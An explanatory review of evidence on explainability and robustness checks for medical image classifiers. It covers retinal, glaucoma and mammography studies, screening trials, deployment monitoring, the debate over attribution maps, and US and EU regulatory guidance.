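Online participants can usually take their time and have no one waiting for the result. Maps may be less useful under time pressure, since checking them takes effort. Correct annotated advice did not significantly shorten reading time in the brain scan trial. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found that many radiologists thought the more detailed explanations were not worth the effort of interpreting. Participants also lack information that would help them reject bad advice. For example, the primary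 care physicians in the dermatology study had only a photograph, with no medical history or patient to examine.

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) notes that very few studies examine AI assistance in real clinical decisions by experts. In a reader study, a missed melanoma only lowers the participant's score. The study does not show whether a colleague would have caught the error, whether the patient would have come back in time, or how many people would have had an unnecessary biopsy.

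## Evidence from new hospitals and screening programmes

Reader studies test clinicians on a fixed set of images, but a hospital that buys a classifier needs to know how the classifier will perform on its own patients. Good maps and robust predictions would be stronger evidence of reliability if classifiers that passed both checks also did well on outside images. The most direct test is to apply both checks and an external validation to the same classifier.

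### Several checks on one retinal screening system

*RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts retinal photographs into those a computer can assess alone and those an ophthalmologist should see. The primary model, a transformer called RETFound, makes the diagnosis, and the verifier, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-B, makes a second one as a check. Both classifiers learned from RFMiD, a public collection of photographs from three cameras, to label each eye as normal or abnormal and to recognise 24 diseases.

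The team compared maps from both models with expert outlines of diabetic retinopathy lesions in 81 photographs from another dataset.

| Model | Map | Hottest pixel on a lesion | Attribution on lesions, relative to an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Grad-CAM | 86.4% | 2.24 times |
| Primary model | Integrated Gradients | 81.5% | 1.71 times |
| Primary model | Attention rollout | 12.3% | 0.98 times |

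Attention rollout located lesions less well than a random map, but its maps were very stable when the team altered the photographs slightly, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between old and new maps. A developer who reported only stability could have presented the least informative of the three maps as reliable.

The team then ran the primary model on ODIR-5K, a dataset from a different population and different cameras. The model's AUROC for normal versus abnormal fell from 0.974 to 0.663, even though its Integrated Gradients maps pointed to a lesion in about four out of five photographs. However, the lesion outlines cover only diabetic retinopathy, so the maps could be right about that disease while the model failed on other conditions. The Grad-CAM result can't be compared with this fall because it comes from the verifier, for which Sulman and colleagues give no outside AUROC.

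Some of the fall comes from the ODIR-5K labels, which the team derived from diagnostic keywords and describes as noisy. A rough calculation shows how bad the labels would have to be to explain all of it. Suppose a share *a* of the eyes labelled abnormal are really normal, a share *b* of those labelled normal are really abnormal, and the mistakes are unrelated to the model's scores. Then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

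If the true AUROC were still 0.974, a measured value of 0.663 would require *a* + *b* to be about 0.66, as it would be if a third of the labels in each group were wrong. So many errors seem unlikely, so a good part of the fall is probably real.

Sulman and colleagues also tested whether maps help identify individual errors. They called a decision unsafe if the model got the normal-or-abnormal result wrong or missed a disease, which happened in 229 of 640 test photographs. A failure predictor that used the primary model's uncertainty, the verifier's disagreement and image quality separated unsafe from safe decisions with an AUROC of 0.757. Adding features of the maps, such as their stability and the agreement between the two models' maps, raised the AUROC to 0.766, which was not a significant gain.

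On ODIR-5K, the complete predictor's AUROC was 0.558, close to chance. The system referred 87.4% of the photographs to an ophthalmologist, a larger share than on the original test set, but the unsafe decisions it accepted still amounted to 6.8% of all photographs, above the 5% target. Since it accepted only 12.6% of photographs, more than half of the accepted decisions were unsafe by the dataset's labels, compared with about 15% on the original test set.

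The perturbation tests also gave mixed results. Average AUROC across all labels declined gradually as simulated faults got worse, but under severe blur 72% of decisions were unsafe. The average predicted risk moved the wrong way, falling from 0.357 on clean photographs to 0.125 on severely blurred ones. Liu and colleagues had seen a milder version of this false confidence in general-purpose models. A separate program that measured sharpness, contrast and similar properties before any diagnosis was more useful, cutting the worst rate of accepted unsafe decisions under corruption from 53.1% to 28.0% of all photographs.

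### Glaucoma classifiers on other datasets

In *Beyond Accuracy: A Controlled Comparative Glaucoma Screening Benchmark*, Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi (August 2026) report a similar loss across several models. They trained six classifiers on each of four public collections of retinal photographs. They then tested every classifier on held-out images from its own collection and on images from the other three, which gave 12 transfers per classifier. The table shows average results for the best classifier, which combined learned and hand-designed image features.

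| | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.897 | 0.580 |
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 56.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 84.3% | 54.3% |

The predicted probabilities were also unreliable. Even for the classifier with the best calibration on other datasets, they differed from the actual frequency of glaucoma by an average of 25 percentage points.

The collections contain between 101 and about 750 images, so a classifier trained on the smallest learned from only about 70. A commercial product with far more training data would probably lose less performance. But a developer with just one of these collections would have seen an AUROC near 0.9 and had no warning of the loss.

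### How real shifts differ from simulated ones

A corruption test changes only the pixels, not the patient or the diagnosis, so the tester can attribute any difference in the classifier's output between an original image and its degraded copy to the corruption. At a new hospital, many things change at once, and no patient has a matching image from the old site.

The four glaucoma collections came from different cameras and countries. Two contained close-ups of the optic disc, and two contained full photographs. The share of images with glaucoma ranged from 25.8% to 73.4%, which changes how often a positive result is correct, an effect that blurring the images would not reveal. For example, if a classifier had 80% sensitivity and specificity everywhere, 92% of the eyes it flagged would have glaucoma at the highest of these rates, but only 58% would at the lowest.

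Prevalence alone cannot explain the benchmark's results, because AUROC does not depend on how common the disease is. The mix of patients within the healthy and glaucoma groups can affect it, however. A hospital clinic's healthy group may consist of people whom opticians referred because their optic discs looked suspicious. These people are harder to distinguish from glaucoma patients than healthy people in the general population are. Labels can also differ between sites if one diagnoses from the photograph alone and another also measures eye pressure and the field of vision.

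Alhasson and colleagues found that some transfers between datasets were much harder than others for every classifier, and that the difficulty depended on which dataset was used for training and which for testing. They conclude that no single factor explains the fall in performance. Their results on image preparation are consistent with this, since unprocessed images gave the best AUROC within a dataset, while cropping to the optic disc gave the best accuracy across datasets.

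### Whether synthetic corruption predicts real shifts

Taori and colleagues' 2020 study is the best-known test of this question outside medicine. They evaluated 204 classifiers of everyday photographs on both artificial corruptions and natural changes, such as newly collected photographs. A classifier that is more accurate on the standard test is usually more accurate on everything else, so they subtracted that advantage:

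effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy expected from the standard test score

After this correction, robustness to artificial corruptions often carried over little or not at all to natural changes.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared models on simulated corruptions and on ACDC, a set of road scenes photographed in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Models that did well on the simulated corruptions tended to do well on ACDC, and the correlation was stronger for performance under the worst corruption. The paper concludes that researchers do not need to collect such images.

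Two differences may explain the disagreement. First, fog and darkness degrade an image much as simulated corruptions do, whereas newly collected photographs differ in content. Second, the road-scene comparison correlates raw performance, and the correlation could be strong just because better models do better on both tests. A hospital choosing between products might still find that correlation useful, but it would not show that corruption tests provide any information beyond ordinary accuracy.

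One medical study suggests that tests with artificially corrupted images can understate how much performance a model loses when the data really changes. *SURE-VQA* (2024) adapted LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images, to one dataset. It then measured how much performance the model kept under blur, noise and brightness changes, and how much it kept on a type of scan or question left out of its training. The model kept more of its performance under medium-strength corruption than on either the new type of scan or the new type of question. This result comes from only one model, and a new type of scan is a bigger change than a new hospital with the same type of scan. It also doesn't show whether the models most robust to blur would be the most robust to real changes in the data.

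Results from single classifiers are another reason not to rely on corruption tests alone. RetinaGuard's primary model declined gradually under corruption, but its AUROC fell by 0.311 on ODIR-5K. Ghosal and colleagues' archived stroke classifier also ranked noisy scans well but did no better than chance on another dataset. Establishing whether corruption tests predict how medical image classifiers perform at new hospitals would take a study like Taori and colleagues', but with images from several hospitals. It would need to test many classifiers and correct for ordinary accuracy.

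### What screening trials measure

A prospective trial measures the results of screening directly, so it doesn't need to establish what predicts success. The largest completed example is the Swedish MASAI trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports its main result. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the radiologists could see suspicious areas marked by the AI.

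*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spanish trial that went further and let the AI clear low-risk examinations with no human reader. The trial applied both strategies to the same 31,301 women. The table combines its results, as summarised on cancer.fr, with MASAI figures from Ciurescu and colleagues and from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

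| | MASAI | Spanish trial |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, standard reading | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| Recalls with AI, relative to standard reading (95% CI) | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |
| Change in reading workload | −44% | −64% |

The Spanish trial failed its test for recalls because they rose by more than its limit allowed. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, notes that the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed the same. Recalls and cancers found both rose with ordinary two-dimensional mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

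Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would have done harm, so MASAI's main measure was interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if the confidence interval excluded a rise of 20% or more, so the result passed narrowly. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% drop to an 18% rise, so they do not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

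Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, at the same specificity of 98.5%. This difference partly reflects the higher detection rate, because the trial calculates sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers. Every extra cancer found therefore raises sensitivity, even one that would never have caused symptoms. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. The position paper describes them as a genuine benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should show how many were simply found early.

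Other programmes have had different results. In the UK, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports 10.4% more cancers with no increase in recalls. But Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 prospective and retrospective studies with 1.03 million screens and found no overall change in cancers detected or recalls. Ciurescu and colleagues argue that recalls depend on the threshold and on how a programme settles disagreements, and that the operator chooses how much workload to save. A hospital that uses the same software with different settings cannot expect the same results.

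These trials evaluate radiologists and software working together in one programme. A trial could succeed even if the software relied on a cue specific to that programme's clinics, as the pneumonia classifiers relied on differences between hospitals. The software could then fail elsewhere.

### Rare groups, new software and new scanners

Even a trial of 100,000 women provides little evidence about small groups. If a group makes up 2% of participants, each arm of a trial like MASAI includes about 1,060 women from that group, of whom about two would have interval cancers. Kelly and colleagues had the same difficulty in their study of past mammograms. For the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower than the first reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference.

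The larger EDITH trial will help somewhat. The National Health Service has begun recruiting for it and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If all of them took part, split equally between two arms, a subgroup making up 2% of participants would have about 12 interval cancers per arm at MASAI's rate, still too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

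Perturbation tests are more efficient here because each image serves as its own comparison. A tester can collect a few hundred cancer images from a rare patient group in hospital archives and measure how many scores drop below the threshold when contrast or sharpness changes. This shows whether a known kind of image change affects the group more, but not whether the disease itself looks different in that group.

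Software also changes faster than researchers can publish trial results. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, before MASAI's interval cancer results appeared. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version was better on average, with an AUROC of 0.928 compared with 0.908. The table shows how many cancers moved into or out of the highest of ten risk categories.

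| | Screen-detected cancers (737) | Interval cancers (200) |
|---|---|---|
| In the top category, version 1.7 | 642 | 90 |
| Moved in with version 2.1 | 58 | 23 |
| Moved out with version 2.1 | 11 | 24 |
| In the top category, version 2.1 | 689 | 89 |

Among the 200 women with interval cancers, the number in the top category fell by only one after the update, but 24 women moved out of the category and 23 moved in. In a programme that gives a second reader only to top-category examinations, the 24 who moved out would lose theirs. The update also put more healthy women in the top category. Among women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, the share in that category rose from 25.2% to 31.4%.

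Scanners vary even within one country. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) covers the settings of 498 UK machines of seven models. Each model had two to seven versions of its workstation software in use, and three to ten versions or settings of the processing that prepares images for display. Some Siemens machines ran at 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others at 150%. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% on an older one.

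Mackenzie and colleagues also cite a study in which an AI began recalling about four times as many women after an upgrade to image processing. The upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images so slightly that people could hardly see it. Recalls returned to normal when the researchers adjusted the threshold. A perturbation test could predict this kind of failure if the tester included small changes in sharpness and counted how many women crossed the threshold. A test limited to heavy blur, or one that reported only AUROC, might miss it.

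Hospitals could go further and run the old and new processing on the same raw mammograms before switching, but Mackenzie and colleagues note that hospitals rarely keep unprocessed images for long.

### Monitoring after deployment

The share of women flagged is the quickest check on a classifier in use. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women a week and the classifier normally flags 6.3% of them. Chance alone would move the weekly figure between about 4.8% and 7.8%. A fourfold rise would be obvious within a day, and a rise to 10.9% within a week. In Kelly and colleagues' silent trial in London, the team noticed the excess and changed the threshold after about two weeks. The share flagged had been above 11% at both services, and it fell to 6.7% at one but only to 10% at the other. The mix of women also varied widely from week to week, which makes a slow drift hard to distinguish from normal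 variation.

A loss of sensitivity is much harder to see. With eight cancers per 1,000 women, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% means less than one extra missed cancer a week. If the human reader misses it too, nobody finds out until the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screen. Tracking the share of exams flagged on each machine and software version gives an earlier hint. In the Swiss programme, the classifier missed more cancers on Philips images and also gave those images much lower scores. A hospital could have noticed the lower scores without waiting for any diagnosis.

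The flagged share would have revealed little about the Transpara update, since the top category grew only from 10.1% to 10.7% of examinations. To detect such changes, a programme can keep a set of past mammograms with known outcomes, including interval cancers, and run every new version on it before installing it. Because these mammograms come from past patients and older machines, the programme needs to add images regularly from each new scanner.

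## Arguments and rules on requiring explanations and robustness tests

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that hospitals may not need an explanation for each prediction if they can measure how a classifier performs on their own patients and monitor it afterwards. For decisions about individual patients, they consider current explanation methods unlikely to bring the trust, transparency and protection against bias that supporters hope for. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, and caution against requiring explanations for models in clinical use.

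### The case against explaining each prediction

Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity* that an attribution map shows clinicians which part of an image influenced the classifier, but not what the classifier detected there. If a map highlights the base of the right lung, the classifier may have responded to a white patch of pneumonia, the outline of the diaphragm or image grain from a particular scanner, and the map could look the same in each case. A developer has time to find out which it was by editing the image, but a doctor seeing patients does not.

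Doctors may read their own expectations into an explanation. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that users often can't judge whether an explanation makes sense for one patient, so they rely on unfounded intuition. This part of their argument is summarised in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), which defends explanations. For example, a radiologist who recognises pneumonia in a white patch may assume that the classifier did too if the map highlights that patch.

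Testing this claim requires an experiment with doctors. Researchers could train two classifiers whose maps both highlight the tumour, one responding to the tumour's shape and the other to scanner grain inside it. If doctors trusted both equally, they would be supplying the reason themselves. The 2023 melanoma study indirectly supports the claim, since clinicians trusted the system more when its explanation overlapped with their own.

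An explanation may also be reliable on average but wrong for the patient at hand. MIT News cites a *Fortune* article about a study Ghassemi co-authored, which distinguishes describing a system broadly from explaining individual decisions. If maps are faithful for 90 patients out of 100, a developer who studies all 100 maps will get a fairly accurate picture of the classifier, but a doctor with one patient can't tell whether that patient's map is among the other 10. To test this, researchers would have to measure faithfulness for each image and report how often it fails, not only the average. They would also have to check whether anything about a map indicates that it is unfaithful. When RetinaGuard's developers tried to detect wrong decisions in a similar way, the maps added little.

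The same objection applies to validation. A doctor who knows that a classifier's sensitivity is 90% still can't tell whether a particular woman is one of the 10% whose cancers it misses, and Grote raises this point against relying on overall performance. However, validation gives a hospital an error rate, which most products' maps lack, and that is a good reason to choose products by validation.

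Researchers could also test whether validation is the better safeguard. They could rank several dozen classifiers by map quality and again by performance at one outside hospital, then see which ranking better predicts performance at a second outside hospital. RetinaGuard's primary model had plausible maps but did badly on an outside dataset. This supports Ghassemi and colleagues, but it is evidence from only one model.

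### False understanding

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow, from explainable ones, for which a separate method produces reasons after the fact. Those reasons may not be the ones behind the prediction, so users can be left with what the paper calls "ersatz understanding". People may also turn explanations into misleading stories. Changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation. After a mistake, an investigator might have to piece together partial explanations of several components, which could make the cause harder to find.

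Part of their argument assumes that the explanation comes from a second, simpler model fitted to the first one's outputs. Such an approximation can't be perfect, because a perfect one would be no different from the original. This assumption fits LIME reasonably well, but Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients use the network itself. The broader warning still applies, since a doctor can misunderstand even a faithful map.

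Researchers could measure false understanding by asking doctors to predict how a classifier will respond to an edited image, such as a radiograph with its stamp painted out. If attribution maps made doctors more confident in these predictions but no more accurate, the understanding would be false. If accuracy also rose, Babic and colleagues would be wrong about those maps.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarises a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi cited an experiment where people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see how it weighed each factor. The weights were part of the model rather than a post-hoc explanation, so the result counts against interpretable models as well as attribution maps. Ghassemi also described research in which experts rated advice as less reliable if they believed it came from AI, but the advice influenced them as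 much as it did non-experts. Surveys of trust may therefore be a poor guide to how doctors will behave.

### The case for explanations

Cinà and colleagues accept much of this evidence but reject the conclusion. They argue that misunderstandings of explanations call for better training and better methods, just as the frequent misuse of p-values is no reason to give up significance testing. They also see no need to choose between explanation and validation. In their view, developers should always evaluate a model thoroughly, and the need for an explanation should depend on the application. Software that reconstructs images in the background might not need one, whereas a tool that predicts complications might.

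Trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date, as happened with the software version in MASAI. Explanations could partly offset these weaknesses. Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins, or show which patient characteristics to balance between the trial's groups.

Some critics compare AI to drugs that work although nobody knows how. Cinà and colleagues reply that medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because they need to control the ways it can fail. They conclude that AI needs closer oversight than other medical interventions because it can also perform worse for some groups, lose reliability when its inputs change and pick up spurious correlations.

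They concede, however, that a single pixel doesn't have a clear meaning in the way that a glucose value in a health record does. A doctor can judge whether a highlighted glucose value makes sense as a reason, but when a map highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the classifier recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. This defence of explanations for individual patients is therefore weakest for the classifiers that use attribution maps.

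### Maps as a debugging tool

Critics and defenders largely agree that explanations can help developers. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may use approximate explanations to generate testable hypotheses, and Ghassemi's talk recommended explanations for auditing and monitoring. A developer can compare thousands of maps, edit images to check a suspicion and retrain the classifier. The researchers who found left–right markers in COVID-19 radiographs worked this way. A false alarm wastes some of a developer's time, but at the bedside it could lead a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis.

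Studies that test whether attribution maps reveal planted faults have had mixed results so far, with maps doing much better on a known tag than on a blurred background. A suspicious map is therefore worth investigating, but normal-looking maps don't show that a classifier is free of faults.

In a more practical test, two teams of developers would examine the same classifiers, some with hidden faults, and only one team would use attribution maps. Researchers could then count the faults each team found, its false alarms and the hours it spent. Without such a test, cases in which maps revealed faults don't show whether developers would have found the same faults by comparing performance across hospitals or patient groups.

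*Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* recommends comparing attribution maps with experts' outlines and testing the maps' stability, but says the maps should never substitute for prospective validation. A map that explains nothing, such as Arun and colleagues' average outline, could still pass both checks.

Maps may also be useful in teaching. Grote cites a study by Tschandl and colleagues in which medical students learned from maps to look for cues they would otherwise have missed. In teaching, whether the cue is medically sound matters more than whether the classifier used it.

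### Trusting a well-tested black box

Reliabilism is the view that good evidence of a model's performance can justify trusting it, even if nobody understands how it works. Grote discusses two versions, including Alex London's. London compares AI with medical interventions whose mechanisms doctors don't fully understand, and argues that regulators should judge both by the same standard, preferably using randomised trials. He also warns that causal explanations are often misleading because medical knowledge is incomplete.

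Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma base trust on four kinds of evidence: validation, robustness analysis, a record of successes and failures in earlier use, and expert knowledge. Perturbation tests fit under robustness analysis. Attribution maps are not on the list, although Durán and Jongsma allow that transparency could be a further safeguard.

Grote's main objection to London is that trial results transfer less well for classifiers than for drugs. A drug's average effect often carries over to similar patients elsewhere, but a classifier can fail at another hospital in the same city because the camera is different. He cites a system for diabetic retinopathy that had outperformed specialists during development. When clinics in Thailand used it, poor lighting made many photographs impossible to grade.

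A reliabilist can answer that this calls for more testing, such as local validation before each installation and monitoring afterwards. That seems right for problems that measurement can detect, like the low scores on Philips mammograms in the Swiss programme. It is less helpful for rare diseases and small groups, where even a large trial includes few cases.

Grote also finds Durán and Jongsma's conditions too vague. Durán and Jongsma define a reliable model as one that is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a poor predecessor could count as reliable. They also do not specify how accurate or robust a medical model has to be. For breast screening, a usable standard would have to state a minimum sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold, and how far each may fall under specified image faults.

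### Models that are interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that developers should build models people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Simple models such as short decision trees are understandable but unlikely to perform as well as neural networks on medical images. Grote therefore favours a moderate version of Rudin's proposal that combines neural networks with more interpretable parts.

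One example is BagNet, a network that scores each small patch of an image separately and then averages the scores:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵣ s(r)

Here s(r) is the score of patch r and n is the number of patches. If four patches score 2, 0, −1 and 3, the image scores 1. A map of the patch scores is exact, because the classifier adds up those same numbers. Grote reports that BagNet came close to the best networks on everyday photographs. But the map doesn't show what the network responded to within a patch, which could be scanner grain. The design also handles poorly any sign that depends on distant parts of an image, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.

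Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues built a mammography model that compares the edge of a mass with typical examples it learned in training. Radiologists had marked the relevant pixels in some of the images, and the training penalised the model for relying on other areas. According to Grote, the model's AUROC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. He considers this approach closer to clinical reasoning than a saliency map, but notes that the study didn't show how well an unconstrained network would have done on the same task, or whether the design reduces doctors' errors.

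Rudin denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate than opaque ones. Grote adds that an opaque model's higher benchmark score may partly come from overfitting to the benchmark, in which case an interpretable model could do better elsewhere. Researchers could test this by training both kinds of model on the same data and comparing them at several new hospitals. A reader study could then measure whether doctors notice more errors when using the interpretable model.

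Babic and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy where fairness requires openness, such as when deciding which patients get scarce dialysis machines. For diagnosis, they prefer the more accurate model. They want regulators to demand more clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. In 2021, they noted that most AI devices on the US market had entered it by showing equivalence to an existing product, usually without a trial.

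### US guidance

The main US document on these questions is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers what developers should submit before selling an AI-enabled device. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that the FDA had made finalising the draft a top priority for the following 12 months, up from the second tier on an earlier list.

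Even a final version would not be binding. The draft says that "should" in such guidance means a recommendation and that developers may use another approach if it satisfies the law, so it can't require an attribution map. It gives heat maps as an example of a display that users can turn on or off. It recommends that developers who include such an option describe it and its possible effect on users' decisions, and that the labelling explain any visualisation that adds context to the output.

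DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reads the FDA's draft as treating transparency and explainability as important to showing that a device is safe and effective. But transparency in the draft covers more than an attribution map provides. Users must be able to access and understand important information, including what the output means, what data the developer used and the model's known limitations. The FDA also wants evidence that the intended users interpret this information correctly, which reader studies can provide.

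The draft's examples of performance metrics for labelling include AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, all with confidence intervals. None of these measures robustness to altered images. However, the draft recommends reporting performance separately by patient group, site and data collection equipment. It warns that a model can learn spurious features of its training data. It also says that relying on test data from one site is generally inappropriate, and that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be suitable.

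### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and, unlike FDA guidance, is binding. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. This covers most diagnostic image classifiers. Three of its articles bear directly on the two checks:

| Article | Main requirement | Relevance to the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately | The instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, where applicable |
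| 14, human oversight | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance and override it | Interpretation tools are an example of something that can help |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system must perform consistently and resist errors, faults and attacks | The instructions must state accuracy levels and metrics |

None of these articles requires an attribution map. A manufacturer could try to meet Article 14 with one, but the reader studies give little reason to assume a map would help doctors override wrong predictions. Evidence from the product's intended users would be more convincing.

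Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't name a robustness metric or set a pass mark. It mentions adversarial examples but not how large a change the model must withstand. The European Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until a standard fixes the method, one manufacturer might report how often blurring an image flips the model's prediction and another how much it lowers sensitivity, which can give very different impressions of the effect of the same blur.

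Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes emergency patient triage, but not classifiers that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The right covers the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, and explaining these need not involve an attribution map.

Under the 2024 text, the high-risk rules would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the three articles don't yet apply to these devices at the end of 2026. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

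### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines cover what researchers disclose in a paper, whether or not a product reaches the market. The Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM), published in 2020 and updated in 2024, covers robustness or sensitivity analysis, methods of explanation, testing on external data and analysis of incorrect results. The 2020 version gives saliency maps as an example of an explanation and says that researchers should report how they validated them.

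For clinical studies, the FDA draft refers developers to three guidelines: SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols, CONSORT-AI for trial results and DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluation. Under CONSORT-AI, authors should state which software version they used, how they handled poor-quality input and the results of any error analysis. If they did no error analysis, they should justify that. The version matters because an update can change which cancers the software flags, as it did in the Norwegian comparison.

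These guidelines ask for disclosure but do not set a performance standard. Authors could follow CLAIM by reporting that they judged a few maps by eye, or that sensitivity fell by half under mild blur. Readers would then have to decide whether that evidence supports the paper's claims about the classifier.
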